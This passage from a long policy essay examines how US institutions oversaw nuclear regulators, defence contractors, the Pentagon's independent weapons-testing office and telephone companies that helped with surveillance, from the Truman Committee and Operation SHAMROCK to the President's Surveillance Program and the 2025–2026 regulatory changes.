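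Officials reportedly said that the documents were internal or preliminary, or that they covered facilities outside the Board's remit, but not that they were too secret for the Board to see. The objection about remit has some basis, since the Board oversees only defence nuclear facilities and some sites contain other kinds. But Congress left it to the Board to judge what information it needs, and the Board says the redactions hide facts that bear on nuclear safety. In April Lee (2026) asked the secretary either to grant the outstanding requests or to deny them formally himself. The secretary had not replied by July. The dispute over the Nevada test site was still going on in late November, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

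The Board still had its legal right of access, but it had lost much of its information and most of its members while the department was increasing weapons production and rewriting safety rules. On 13 August 2026 the department announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four. It argued that holding contractors to results would work better than making them follow procedures. Edwards (2026) reported in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* that the department also aimed to strengthen national security work. In a letter of 20 November published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general whether contractors had drafted any of the changes and whether anyone had assessed their effect on safety.

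### The 2025 orders and the NRC

The NRC has the power that the Board lacks, because a company cannot legally run a civilian power reactor without an NRC licence. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders that changed how the NRC uses this power and expanded the ways to avoid it.

Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months. Executive Order 14299 required the Army to have a reactor, regulated by the Army itself, running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028. It also required the energy secretary to start designating AI data centres at or linked to Department of Energy sites as critical defence facilities, and the reactors powering them as defence infrastructure. The department could then approve those reactors under its own authority. Executive Order 14301 created a pilot programme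 in which the department authorises privately developed test reactors outside its national laboratories.

Trump's case for the orders rested on cost and delay. Executive Order 14300 said that between 1954 and 1978 the government had authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. It also said that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, which makes slow reviews expensive. These figures don't show how much of the decline was the regulator's fault, since high construction costs and weaker growth in electricity demand also deterred utilities. But the complaint about slow licensing is old and has some substance. The average review of a construction permit had already grown from about a year in 1965 to more than eighteen months in 1970.

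The reformers also reasonably argue that some radiation rules are stricter than the evidence requires. In 1968 most nuclear plants released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1 per cent of what it allowed in gases. The AEC nevertheless proposed in 1971 to cut these limits about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public, and radiation protection professionals objected. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop its requirement that companies keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and to rely on defined thresholds instead. *Proposed NRC Rule Seeks to Accelerate Nuclear Energy Tech Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the NRC had presented an earlier proposal on nuclear materials as a way to speed up the use of new technology.

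The routes around the NRC are harder to defend on these grounds. The Energy Department has to build up a commercial industry, and for some reactors it will now also be the safety authority, much as the AEC was. Supporters can cite the Navy, which has long regulated its own reactors and has a strong safety record, but the Navy has no commercial industry to build up. Three House Democrats raised a similar concern about the department in August 2025, when they questioned its involvement in matters that the law reserves to the NRC. According to the American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025), they reminded the energy secretary that Congress had broken up the AEC partly to increase public confidence in nuclear safety.

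The NRC's independence also depends on who sits on it. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. The 1974 act allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause. The remaining commissioners kept all their licensing powers, but they now had reason to think that resisting the White House could get them fired. The NRC's *Commission Correspondence* (2026) records that the agency sent its regulatory priorities to the White House budget office in January 2026.

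By September 2026 the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC, said they supported efficient regulation but doubted whether anyone had studied the combined effect of so many changes. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked what evidence would make the NRC restore a rule it had dropped. They also asked for every formal dissent by NRC staff and every letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards about the changes. The AEC had tried to keep internal doubts of this kind private in 1956 and 1971.

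## Defence contractors: wartime investigation, mergers and the independent test office

The armed forces both buy and inspect weapons. They want equipment that works, but they also want it on time, and since the mergers of the 1990s they have often had only one supplier to choose from. Two bodies outside the purchasing chain have checked this work. A Senate committee began investigating war production in 1941, and its budget grew during the war. A Pentagon office that has reported on new weapons since the 1980s lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

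### The Truman Committee

By early 1941 Congress had appropriated $10 billion for defence contracts. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, heard stories of mismanagement and made a 10,000-mile tour of military bases. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*, he found contractors earning a fixed profit no matter how inefficiently they worked, and a few eastern corporations receiving a disproportionate share of the contracts. He proposed a special committee to investigate. Senior military officials objected, recalling the trouble that a similar committee had caused President Lincoln in the Civil War. The Senate approved the committee anyway on 1 March 1941.

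The bipartisan committee could summon witnesses, demand documents and publish reports, but it could not cancel a contract or punish anyone. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*, Truman promised neither to "muckrake the defense program" nor to avoid unsavoury facts. He avoided the Civil War committee's mistake of interfering in military strategy. The committee could also keep sensitive work confidential. It printed its *Report on Tank Lighter Program of the Navy Department*, about landing craft for tanks, as a secret document.

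The committee's hardest case concerned Curtiss-Wright, the country's second-largest war contractor. In January 1943 army inspectors at the company's huge engine plant in Lockland, Ohio, complained to the committee that they were being encouraged to ignore inspection procedures and approve faulty material, according to HistoryNet. According to the committee's own account, in the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation*, a preliminary inquiry found considerable basis for the complaints. The committee thought that senior company officials and the army's top supervisors should have known about any such problems.

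The committee first passed the complaints to Curtiss-Wright and the Army Air Forces. Four months later, they had found little wrong, so the committee took 1,300 pages of testimony itself. Time's *Truman v. a Giant* (1943) reported the committee's conclusion that the company was producing defective material and causing the government to accept it. The Justice Department sued the company and eight of its officers for damages. Curtiss-Wright denied knowingly selling defective parts, and the under secretary of war called the situation much less sensational than the report suggested. In 1944 a court martial found three army officers who had worked at the plant guilty of neglect of duty.

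The army had strong reason to check these engines carefully, since its own airmen would die if they failed. But it also needed engines in large numbers, and its inspectors worked every day alongside the company's managers. Rejecting a batch slowed production immediately, whereas a bad engine might fail months later on another continent. Inspectors therefore needed to be able to report problems to someone outside the army.

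The inquiry disrupted engine production. Later that year Time reported that output at Lockland had fallen 85 per cent from its March peak, and that industry talk included accounts of frightened inspectors. The fall probably overstates the loss of usable engines, because the March figure included engines that had passed under lax inspection. It was also temporary. According to the Cincinnati Post's *Engine Production at Wright ‘Way Up’*, two of the committee's senators later said that output had started rising after an August hearing and was "way up".

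Military Wiki's *Truman Committee* repeats the usual estimate that the whole committee saved $10–15 billion, on a budget that grew from $15,000 to $360,000 over three years. Nobody can check the savings precisely, because nobody knows what the military would have spent without the committee. But even a small fraction of $10 billion would have repaid the committee's budget many times over.

Several things made such scrutiny possible in wartime. The committee answered to the Senate and bought nothing from the companies it investigated. Truman belonged to the president's party, so the administration could not easily dismiss him as a partisan. He also presented waste and bad engines as threats to the war effort, which made national security an argument for investigating. Posner and Vermeule's claim that people pay closer attention to public affairs in an emergency fits this case well, because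 the public could read about the engines.

### From 51 suppliers to five

The Pentagon could choose among many large suppliers until the end of the Cold War. In 1993, with budgets falling, Defense Secretary Les Aspin invited the heads of the leading contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. His deputy, William Perry, told them the department could not keep them all in business and expected many to merge or leave the industry. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, called the dinner "the Last Supper". The Pentagon also began letting merged companies charge some of their restructuring costs to defence contracts. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

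The Pentagon later regretted the result. Its report to the White House, *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), covered the decline in the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which sell major systems directly to the government. According to a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022), the number fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. Suppliers of tactical missiles fell from 13 to three and suppliers of fixed-wing aircraft from eight to three, according to figures from the report quoted in the blog post *What’s missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (Acquisition Talk, 2022). The White House's *Department of Defense Releases New Report on Safeguarding Our National Security* (2022) called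 the consolidation "extreme" and a risk to national security.

The dinner probably sped up mergers that would have happened anyway, since the shrinking budget could not have supported 51 companies. It had a larger effect on antitrust enforcement, because a competition authority finds it hard to argue that a merger will hurt the customer when the only large customer has asked for it. The authorities could act when the Pentagon changed its mind. In 1998 the Justice Department, with Pentagon support, sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies dropped the deal. Enforcement in these mergers largely followed the Pentagon's wishes, whereas in the AT&T case William Baxter had enforced antitrust law against them.

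### The F-35 and the missing data

Once the government has bought a weapon, it may have to rely on one company to maintain it, even if the market has several manufacturers. Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter is the most expensive example. To repair an aircraft, a military depot or a rival company needs *technical data*, such as drawings, repair instructions and details of the software, and the legal right to use it. When the programme began in 2001, the Pentagon planned to leave much of the maintenance to the contractor and did not buy many of these rights. Frank Kendall, then air force secretary, called this a "serious mistake" in 2023.

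GAO reports describe the consequences. In 2023 GAO found that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions only about 55 per cent of the time that March, far below the programme's goals. More than 10,000 components were waiting for repair. The military was behind schedule in setting up its own depots, and a lack of technical data was hampering maintenance at the bases. In 2024 GAO reported that the estimated lifetime cost of sustaining the fleet had risen from $1.1 trillion in 2018 to $1.58 trillion in 2023.

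Missing data did not cause all of this. Inflation and a decision to keep the aircraft in service longer raised the estimate, and shortages of spare parts kept aircraft on the ground. But without the data the government cannot easily hire someone else, or judge whether the contractor's repair prices are reasonable. A customer that depends on its supplier therefore loses information as well as bargaining power.

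It is also difficult to undo. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a bill from May 2026, would require the defense secretary to produce a plan for GAO's recommendations on F-35 data, including one from 2014. The secretary would then have to list the critical rights the military needs and estimate their cost. Lockheed Martin has little reason to sell them cheaply now, because the aircraft are already in service and no other company can offer the same data.

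### Why exclusion is a weak threat

In theory the government can bar a dishonest contractor from new contracts by suspending or debarring it. The rules treat this as a way to protect the government, not to punish the contractor. Existing contracts normally continue, and an agency can still award new ones if it has a compelling reason, such as needing a weapon that nobody else makes.

The threat of losing government work depends heavily on competition. In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two were competing for satellite launches. The Air Force moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed Martin, which it could do only because Lockheed Martin could also launch the satellites. It also suspended three Boeing units for about twenty months, but made exceptions when it needed Boeing's rockets.

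In 2006 the two companies combined their government launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The Federal Trade Commission allowed it after the Defense Department advised that the benefits to national security outweighed the harm to competition. Until SpaceX qualified for these launches nine years later, the Air Force could not have repeated what it did in 2003, because barring the joint venture would have grounded the government's own satellites.

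A large contractor can still be fined or sued, and its executives can be prosecuted. But these penalties come after the damage, and only if someone discovers it. A customer that cannot threaten to leave therefore has a greater need for independent information about what it is buying.

### An office that tests weapons for Congress

In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon official whose office oversees the testing of new weapons. The Senate vote was 91 to 5. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) traces the decision to scandals over poor testing, including the M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

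Operational testing assesses whether a weapon would be useful in combat, rather than whether it meets its technical specifications, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. Ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use the weapon in realistic conditions against realistic threats. In 1986 Congress made the office responsible for live-fire testing too, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

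The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* makes the test office's director and staff independent of every Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons. The director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary, and a major programme cannot move to full production until the director's report on it arrives. The office can approve or reject test plans, but it cannot stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon that fails, so it relies on Congress to act on poor results.

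Congress did so with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, a combat headset that Microsoft was developing for the Army. In a 2022 operational test, soldiers hit fewer targets with the headset than with their existing equipment and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one symptom, such as headache, nausea or eyestrain. That winter Congress refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 headsets and provided $40 million to develop a better version. The Pentagon's inspector general had already warned that soldiers might not want to use the headset, so the decision cannot be attributed to the test office alone, but the office supplied evidence that Microsoft and the Army had little reason to publicize.

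### The order of May 2025

The office is independent of the people who buy weapons but not of the defense secretary, who sets its staff size. On 27 May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), also ended its contractor support within seven days, put all its senior civilian leaders on leave and appointed an acting director from the Navy.

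Hegseth justified the cuts by writing that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The complaint about delay is worth considering, since troops can also die waiting for equipment and the armed services have their own test agencies. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the cuts could speed up the fielding of weapons but might remove an independent check. The services' test agencies cannot fully replace that check because they belong to the services that want the weapons.

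Some critics suspected another motive. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) reported that the order was at least partly a response to the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project. Its sources were anonymous and the memorandum does not mention the project, so this remains an allegation. The Pentagon has done little to dispel it and, according to Warren's letter, had still not given Congress the analysis behind the cuts by May 2026.

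Counts of the office's earlier size differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's figure of 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, based on a GAO audit. The posts listed by division in that audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. By any of these counts, the order removed most of the posts. Warren's letter cites only the fall to 30 and omits the partial recovery, which also matters.

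GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some were overseeing weapons in fields they did not know well. The office lost access to test data for about two months because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, managed the data under one of the contracts Hegseth had ended. It also lost some of the secure rooms staff need for classified work.

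The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some were removed because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office decided that others no longer needed its attention. It stopped overseeing operational tests of the Army's new XM7 rifle but kept live-fire oversight, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The failures of an earlier Army rifle had helped persuade Congress to create the office.

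Fast-track programmes are a larger gap in the office's oversight. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of "middle tier" programmes, which skip some of the usual steps so that weapons reach troops sooner. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110, as Scanlon (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Its staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid testing.

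### What was left in 2026

The office continued to publish unwelcome results. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated four of the 11 systems it could assess (36 per cent) fully effective in operation, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. It rated three of 13 suitable, meaning reliable, safe and maintainable enough for use in the field. These results show that the smaller office had not started approving everything, although about eight months of the reporting year had passed before Hegseth's order. Too few systems were assessed to show that weapons are getting worse.

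By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from public view on its website. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The risk is plausible, because AI makes it easy to search and compare thousands of pages. But the reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary could already have copied them. In mid-August POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them, and it published its own links. The removal therefore probably inconvenienced voters and journalists more than it did foreign intelligence services.

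The Pentagon had done something similar after the attacks of 2001, when it kept the annual report off its public website. The Center for Public Integrity noted that reporters and the public could still get a printed copy. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version with no restrictions on sharing it, so lawmakers should still receive the findings even if the website stays closed.

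Congress has tried to repair some of the damage. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The House bill for fiscal 2027 includes a section on deputy directors for the office, according to the legislation-tracking site BillSponsor. Hegseth's reorganisation had abolished these senior posts, which kept the office running when administrations changed.

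The office now also has to evaluate military AI, including systems built on the models that AI labs sell to the Pentagon. Its usual method suits AI models less well than tanks, which stay much the same after testing, because developers may update a model every few months. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that many AI systems are difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods are still emerging.

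Amy Henninger, who became director in March 2026, once worked for an AI start-up and later advised the test office on software and cybersecurity. Before her confirmation, in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, she proposed testing software repeatedly throughout its life and using simulations more. She also promised to keep the services from influencing her oversight decisions. Repeated testing is probably the right approach, but it takes more staff time than a single test before production.

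DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, may not have the people it needs to test AI systems. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, says that measuring the performance and risks of these systems requires expertise in software integration and data analytics, and lists this expertise among the needs of the testing workforce. The Pentagon made its recent cuts to the office before anyone had studied which skills would be missing afterward, and the chapter says the office now plans to do that study.

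## Telegraph and telephone companies: secret interception from 1945 to the immunity law of 2008

Telegraph and telephone companies gave the intelligence agencies their customers' messages, and hardly anyone outside the agencies knew, whereas weapons makers sold the armed forces products that Congress could see and count. The first of two such interception arrangements, Operation SHAMROCK, ran from 1945 to 1975. After its exposure, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which required court orders and made companies liable for helping without lawful authority. In October 2001, President George W. Bush bypassed that law with the help of telephone companies, and in 2008 Congress ended the lawsuits against them.

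### Telegrams for the army

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international message, and they passed copies of foreign traffic to army intelligence. The army wanted to keep receiving these copies in peacetime. On 18 August 1945 it sent two men to New York to ask the main international telegraph companies for help. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a Senate report from 1976, gives the fullest account of what followed. An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". Western Union agreed to help unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The two men then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company refusing. ITT gave way the same day, and RCA also agreed, both on condition that the attorney general approved.

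The Communications Act of 1934 barred telegraph employees from disclosing messages to outsiders, and the companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. Executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would report them. The executives were willing to overrule their lawyers if the attorney general would protect them from the consequences. No surviving document shows that he promised this in 1945, but all three companies were taking part by early October.

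In 1947 the companies asked for assurances again, this time from the president as well. Defense Secretary James Forrestal met ITT and RCA that December. He said he spoke for President Truman and promised that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office sought an amendment to make the programme legal. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in a closed session, though not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative let it lapse to avoid an open Senate debate. The next defense secretary, Louis Johnson, renewed the promise in 1949. As far as the committee could establish, the companies never asked for another.

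RCA lent the army office space in New York, where soldiers in civilian clothes sorted the company's paper tapes. At Western Union, the company's own employees photographed messages, and a courier collected the film at about four each morning. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over the programme when Truman created the agency in 1952.

RCA began storing telegrams on magnetic tape in the early 1960s and ITT soon followed, which let the NSA search them by computer for particular names. The agency already kept a "watch list" of Americans, and from 1967 it added antiwar and civil rights activists at the request of other agencies. The list had 600 American names at its height in 1973, according to *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999), a memoir by one of the committee's lawyers. In SHAMROCK's later years,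 NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The CIA rented an office in Manhattan, disguised as a television tape business, where the NSA could copy the reels.

The companies believed the NSA wanted only foreign governments' messages, but none of them asked whether it was reading their American customers' telegrams. By the 1960s few people at the companies knew about the arrangement. A Western Union executive came across the microfilm machine on the transmission floor and had to ask whose it was. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, thought no president since Truman had known of the programme.

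Both sides said that the companies received no money or favours. If so, all they got was the promise not to prosecute, which came from officials who had left government decades before the programme ended. SHAMROCK fits Robert Higgs's ratchet well, since a wartime power outlived the war by thirty years. The power lasted partly because a few middle managers in each company kept the arrangement going, assuming that someone senior had once approved it.

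### The Church Committee and the law of 1978

In 1975 the Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. Snider and a colleague were assigned to investigate the NSA but found nothing for months. Then a presidential commission sent over a list of the CIA's past misdeeds, which mentioned the Manhattan office. The NSA avoided Snider's questions until a newspaper story in August forced it to explain itself. By then the defense secretary had ended SHAMROCK. The NSA said the programme was no longer producing much and the risk of exposure had grown.

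President Ford telephoned senators to ask them not to publish, and his attorney general, Edward Levi, objected in particular to naming the companies. Snider agreed with Levi, and had told the committee's chief counsel that the companies had acted out of patriotism and that exposing them would bring lawsuits and scare off others whose help the country might need. The chief counsel answered that the companies had a duty to protect their customers' privacy. The committee voted, largely along party lines, to publish the names, and Church read the report aloud on 6 November 1975. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had published material over a president's objection that it was secret.

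The Senate had given the committee the power to publish, but the committee still relied on the agencies for its evidence. The companies said they could find no record of any agreement with the NSA, and the Church Committee (1975) told its public hearing that the companies had decided at the start not to keep documents. In March 1976, months after the hearing, the NSA produced a file that one of its employees had been holding. Nine more documents were found in the National Archives in April. These papers revealed ITT's first refusal and the attempt to change the law in 1948.

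Antiwar protesters soon filed the lawsuits that Snider had predicted, against both the agencies and the telegraph companies. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 1978 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it. Without the secret evidence, the protesters could not prove that anyone had read their messages.

Congress passed FISA that October, creating a secret court of federal judges to approve foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. To get an order, the government normally had to show probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Only the government argued before the court, but the judges were independent of the agencies. The act made exceptions for short emergencies and for the first fifteen days after a declaration of war. Together with the criminal wiretap laws, it was supposed to be the only legal route for such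 surveillance.

FISA also changed what a company needed before it could safely help. AT&T had told congressional investigators that it allowed a national security wiretap whenever the FBI director requested one by letter, and that it never checked the basis for the request. From 1978 a company needed either a court order or a written certification, from the attorney general or certain other officials, that the law required no order and that the request met every statutory requirement. Either document made the company immune from suit, but a company that helped without one risked prosecution and claims for damages from its customers. An official who wanted to evade the court would therefore need a company willing to take that risk.

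### The authorisation of October 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the head of the CIA asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether his agency could do more against terrorism. Hayden said it could not under its existing powers, then listed what would be useful with wider ones. His list became the President's Surveillance Program, which Bush authorised on 4 October. The official public account is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA Office of the Inspector General gave more detail in a secret draft that leaked in 2013.

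The programme let the NSA intercept calls and emails entering or leaving the United States without a court order if it had grounds to link one of the parties to terrorism. It also let the agency collect telephone and internet metadata (records of who contacted whom and when, without the content) in bulk. The NSA Office of the Inspector General noted in declassified appendices that the first authorisation was loose enough to cover messages sent and received inside the country. A second version, signed four weeks later, excluded those messages but lowered the standard from "probable cause" to "reasonable grounds".

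Bush personally decided who outside the operation could know about it, which disabled most of the government's internal checks. A single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, wrote the opinions that supported the programme. He argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the first authorisation on the day he learned of the programme. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002.

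Bush had to renew the programme roughly every 45 days, and each renewal relied on a fresh assessment of the terrorist threat. Intelligence staff called these assessments the "scary memos". The CIA analysts who wrote the early ones did not know what they were for. If a draft made too weak a case for renewal, the agency's lawyers asked for more threat information.

In April 2015, after The New York Times sued, the government released a censored version of the inspectors general's full report, which had been classified. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's account of the report, the administration told the FISA court's chief judge, Royce Lamberth, about the programme in early 2002, partly because a Justice Department lawyer had discovered it. Nobody had briefed the lawyer, James Baker, who was responsible for applications to the court. He noticed odd wording in one application,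 worked out that a secret programme lay behind it and insisted that Lamberth should know. The White House then let Hayden brief Lamberth, and later his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who was allowed to read a short legal memorandum but not to keep it. The government never brought the programme before the court as a case, so neither judge could rule on it.

### How the telephone companies were asked

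Within weeks of the attacks, two companies, which the leaked draft calls Companies A and B, contacted the NSA and asked "what can we do to help?" Company B offered records of domestic calls, but the NSA had no authority to take them and suggested it try the FBI instead.

After Bush signed the authorisation, NSA staff met officials from Companies A, B and C and told them that participation was voluntary. All three companies agreed, and together they gave the NSA access to about 81 per cent of calls into and out of the country. They began supplying calls before Hayden sent his first formal request on 16 October. In that letter, he wrote that the president had authorised the assistance with the legal concurrence of the attorney general. By December 2006 the NSA had prepared 147 such letters for five companies.

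These letters did not match the certification described in the 1978 law. They came from the head of the agency that wanted the data, and they reported the attorney general's agreement but did not include his own statement that the law required no warrant. Company C seems to have noticed this weakness. In June 2003, citing its potential liability, it asked for the attorney general's written opinion and an order to comply. Ashcroft sent a letter that August, almost two years after the company had started helping. Nobody at Company D, an internet provider, had the right security clearance, so the NSA stored the company's letters.

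Other companies did not take part. The NSA's general counsel said that Company F, another internet provider, stayed out because it was concerned about liability. When Company G's general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer, the NSA dropped the request because it did not want another person to know. A company that wanted its own legal advice, instead of relying on the government's, could therefore lose the invitation.

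The best-known refusal came from Qwest, a telephone company based in Denver. In May 2006 its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, said through his lawyer that the government had asked for customers' call records in the autumn of 2001. He said he refused after learning that it had no warrant and did not want to go to the FISA court. He later claimed, while fighting charges of insider trading, that Qwest had lost government contracts as punishment. A jury convicted him of insider trading, and no court has confirmed his claim about the contracts.

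The leaked draft says the NSA asked a "Company E" for call records to help protect the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City. It doesn't name Qwest, but Qwest was the main local telephone company there. Company E's chief executive agreed in February 2002, but its general counsel eventually decided against helping. If Company E was Qwest, the refusal was slower and less clear-cut than Nacchio suggested.

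Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, supplied the best public evidence of how the interception worked. In 2003 AT&T set up a locked room in its building on Folsom Street in San Francisco. Klein maintained equipment nearby and learned from company wiring documents that optical splitters were copying the light signals that carried internet traffic and sending the copies into the room. According to Klein, the technician who worked in the room had clearance from the NSA. In January 2006 Klein took the documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

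The documents strongly suggested that AT&T was copying whole streams of traffic, which would have included messages between Americans. But Klein did not work in the room, so he could not say which messages the machines inside selected or kept. According to the leaked draft, the NSA chose links carrying mostly foreign traffic. Both accounts could be true, because a link carrying mostly foreign messages can still carry many domestic ones.

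### The Justice Department revolt

After Yoo left the Justice Department in 2003, two other lawyers there, Jack Goldsmith and Patrick Philbin, reviewed his work. Yoo had argued that Congress never meant FISA to govern wartime operations, but he had not mentioned the clause that lets the president conduct surveillance without warrants for fifteen days after a declaration of war. Congress would have had little reason to include that clause if the act did not apply in wartime. Goldsmith and Philbin also found that Yoo had misdescribed some of the NSA's activities, so his opinions could not cover them.

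In March 2004 Ashcroft fell seriously ill and his deputy, James Comey, took over his powers. Comey refused to approve the programme's next renewal. On 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the document to Ashcroft's hospital room. Ashcroft told them that he had legal concerns of his own and that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush renewed the programme the next morning with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's.

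Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted resignation letters. Mueller cited "the plain language of the FISA statute". Bush met Comey and Mueller on 12 March, and within a week he agreed to stop the activities the lawyers objected to.

The inspectors general could not publicly describe those activities in 2009, but the leaked draft identifies the main one as the bulk collection of internet metadata. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that FISA and the criminal wiretap law prohibited this collection. The NSA stopped it on 26 March, but in July the FISA court approved nearly the same collection, with limits on which links the NSA could use and how many people could see the data. The NSA also continued to intercept international calls without warrants. Goldsmith and Philbin had based a new justification for this on Congress's 2001 vote to authorise military force against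 those responsible for the attacks.

The lawyers' revolt was a real but limited check, because they worked for the president, acted in secret and would have lost their influence if he had accepted their resignations. The companies received a hint that something was wrong when the NSA, in its letters of 12 March 2004, cited the approval of the president's counsel instead of citing the attorney general as before. Companies A and B continued to supply call records until the programme ended.

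### Exposure and the return to the court

The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception on 16 December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Within weeks the NSA had briefed nearly all the judges of the FISA court. On 24 January 2006 the attorney general sent Companies A, B and C the certification described in the 1978 law, more than four years after they began helping.

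One company would no longer supply call records on the president's request alone and wanted a court order, which the FISA court issued on 24 May 2006. The company had supplied the records for years while the practice was secret, which supports the view that publicity, more than principle, makes firms resist. The order also shows that formal legal process may change little. By the NSA's account, it gave the agency essentially the same authority as before, though it allowed fewer people to see the data and required more reporting to the Justice Department.

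Court review had more effect on the interception of calls and emails. Under orders the court signed in January 2007, the number of foreign telephone numbers and email addresses the NSA was monitoring fell from 11,000 to 3,000. The agency blamed the paperwork and pressed for a new law. Congress passed a temporary one that August and a lasting one in July 2008, which included Section 702, the basis for the later PRISM programme. The inspectors general observed that the 2008 law allowed broader interception of international communications than Bush had authorised in the part of the programme he acknowledged. The court was again overseeing surveillance, but the surveillance powers had grown, as Higgs would predict.

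### How useful the programme was

Hayden told investigators that the programme was extremely valuable, and he had told the Senate in 2006 that it would almost certainly have found two of the September 11 hijackers. But analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center, who used its reports, called it "one tool in the tool box". Most of the leads it sent to the FBI had no connection to terrorism, and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the programme generally played a limited role in the bureau's counterterrorism work. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion because the agency had never set up a way to measure the programme's value.

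The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained that the public report of 2009 revealed very little. The version released in 2015 added figures from the FBI's own reviews. The FBI found that 1.2 per cent of the tips it received between 2001 and 2004 had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist or leading to a deportation. It then checked leads from intercepted calls and emails that it received between August 2004 and January 2006, and found that none had been useful.

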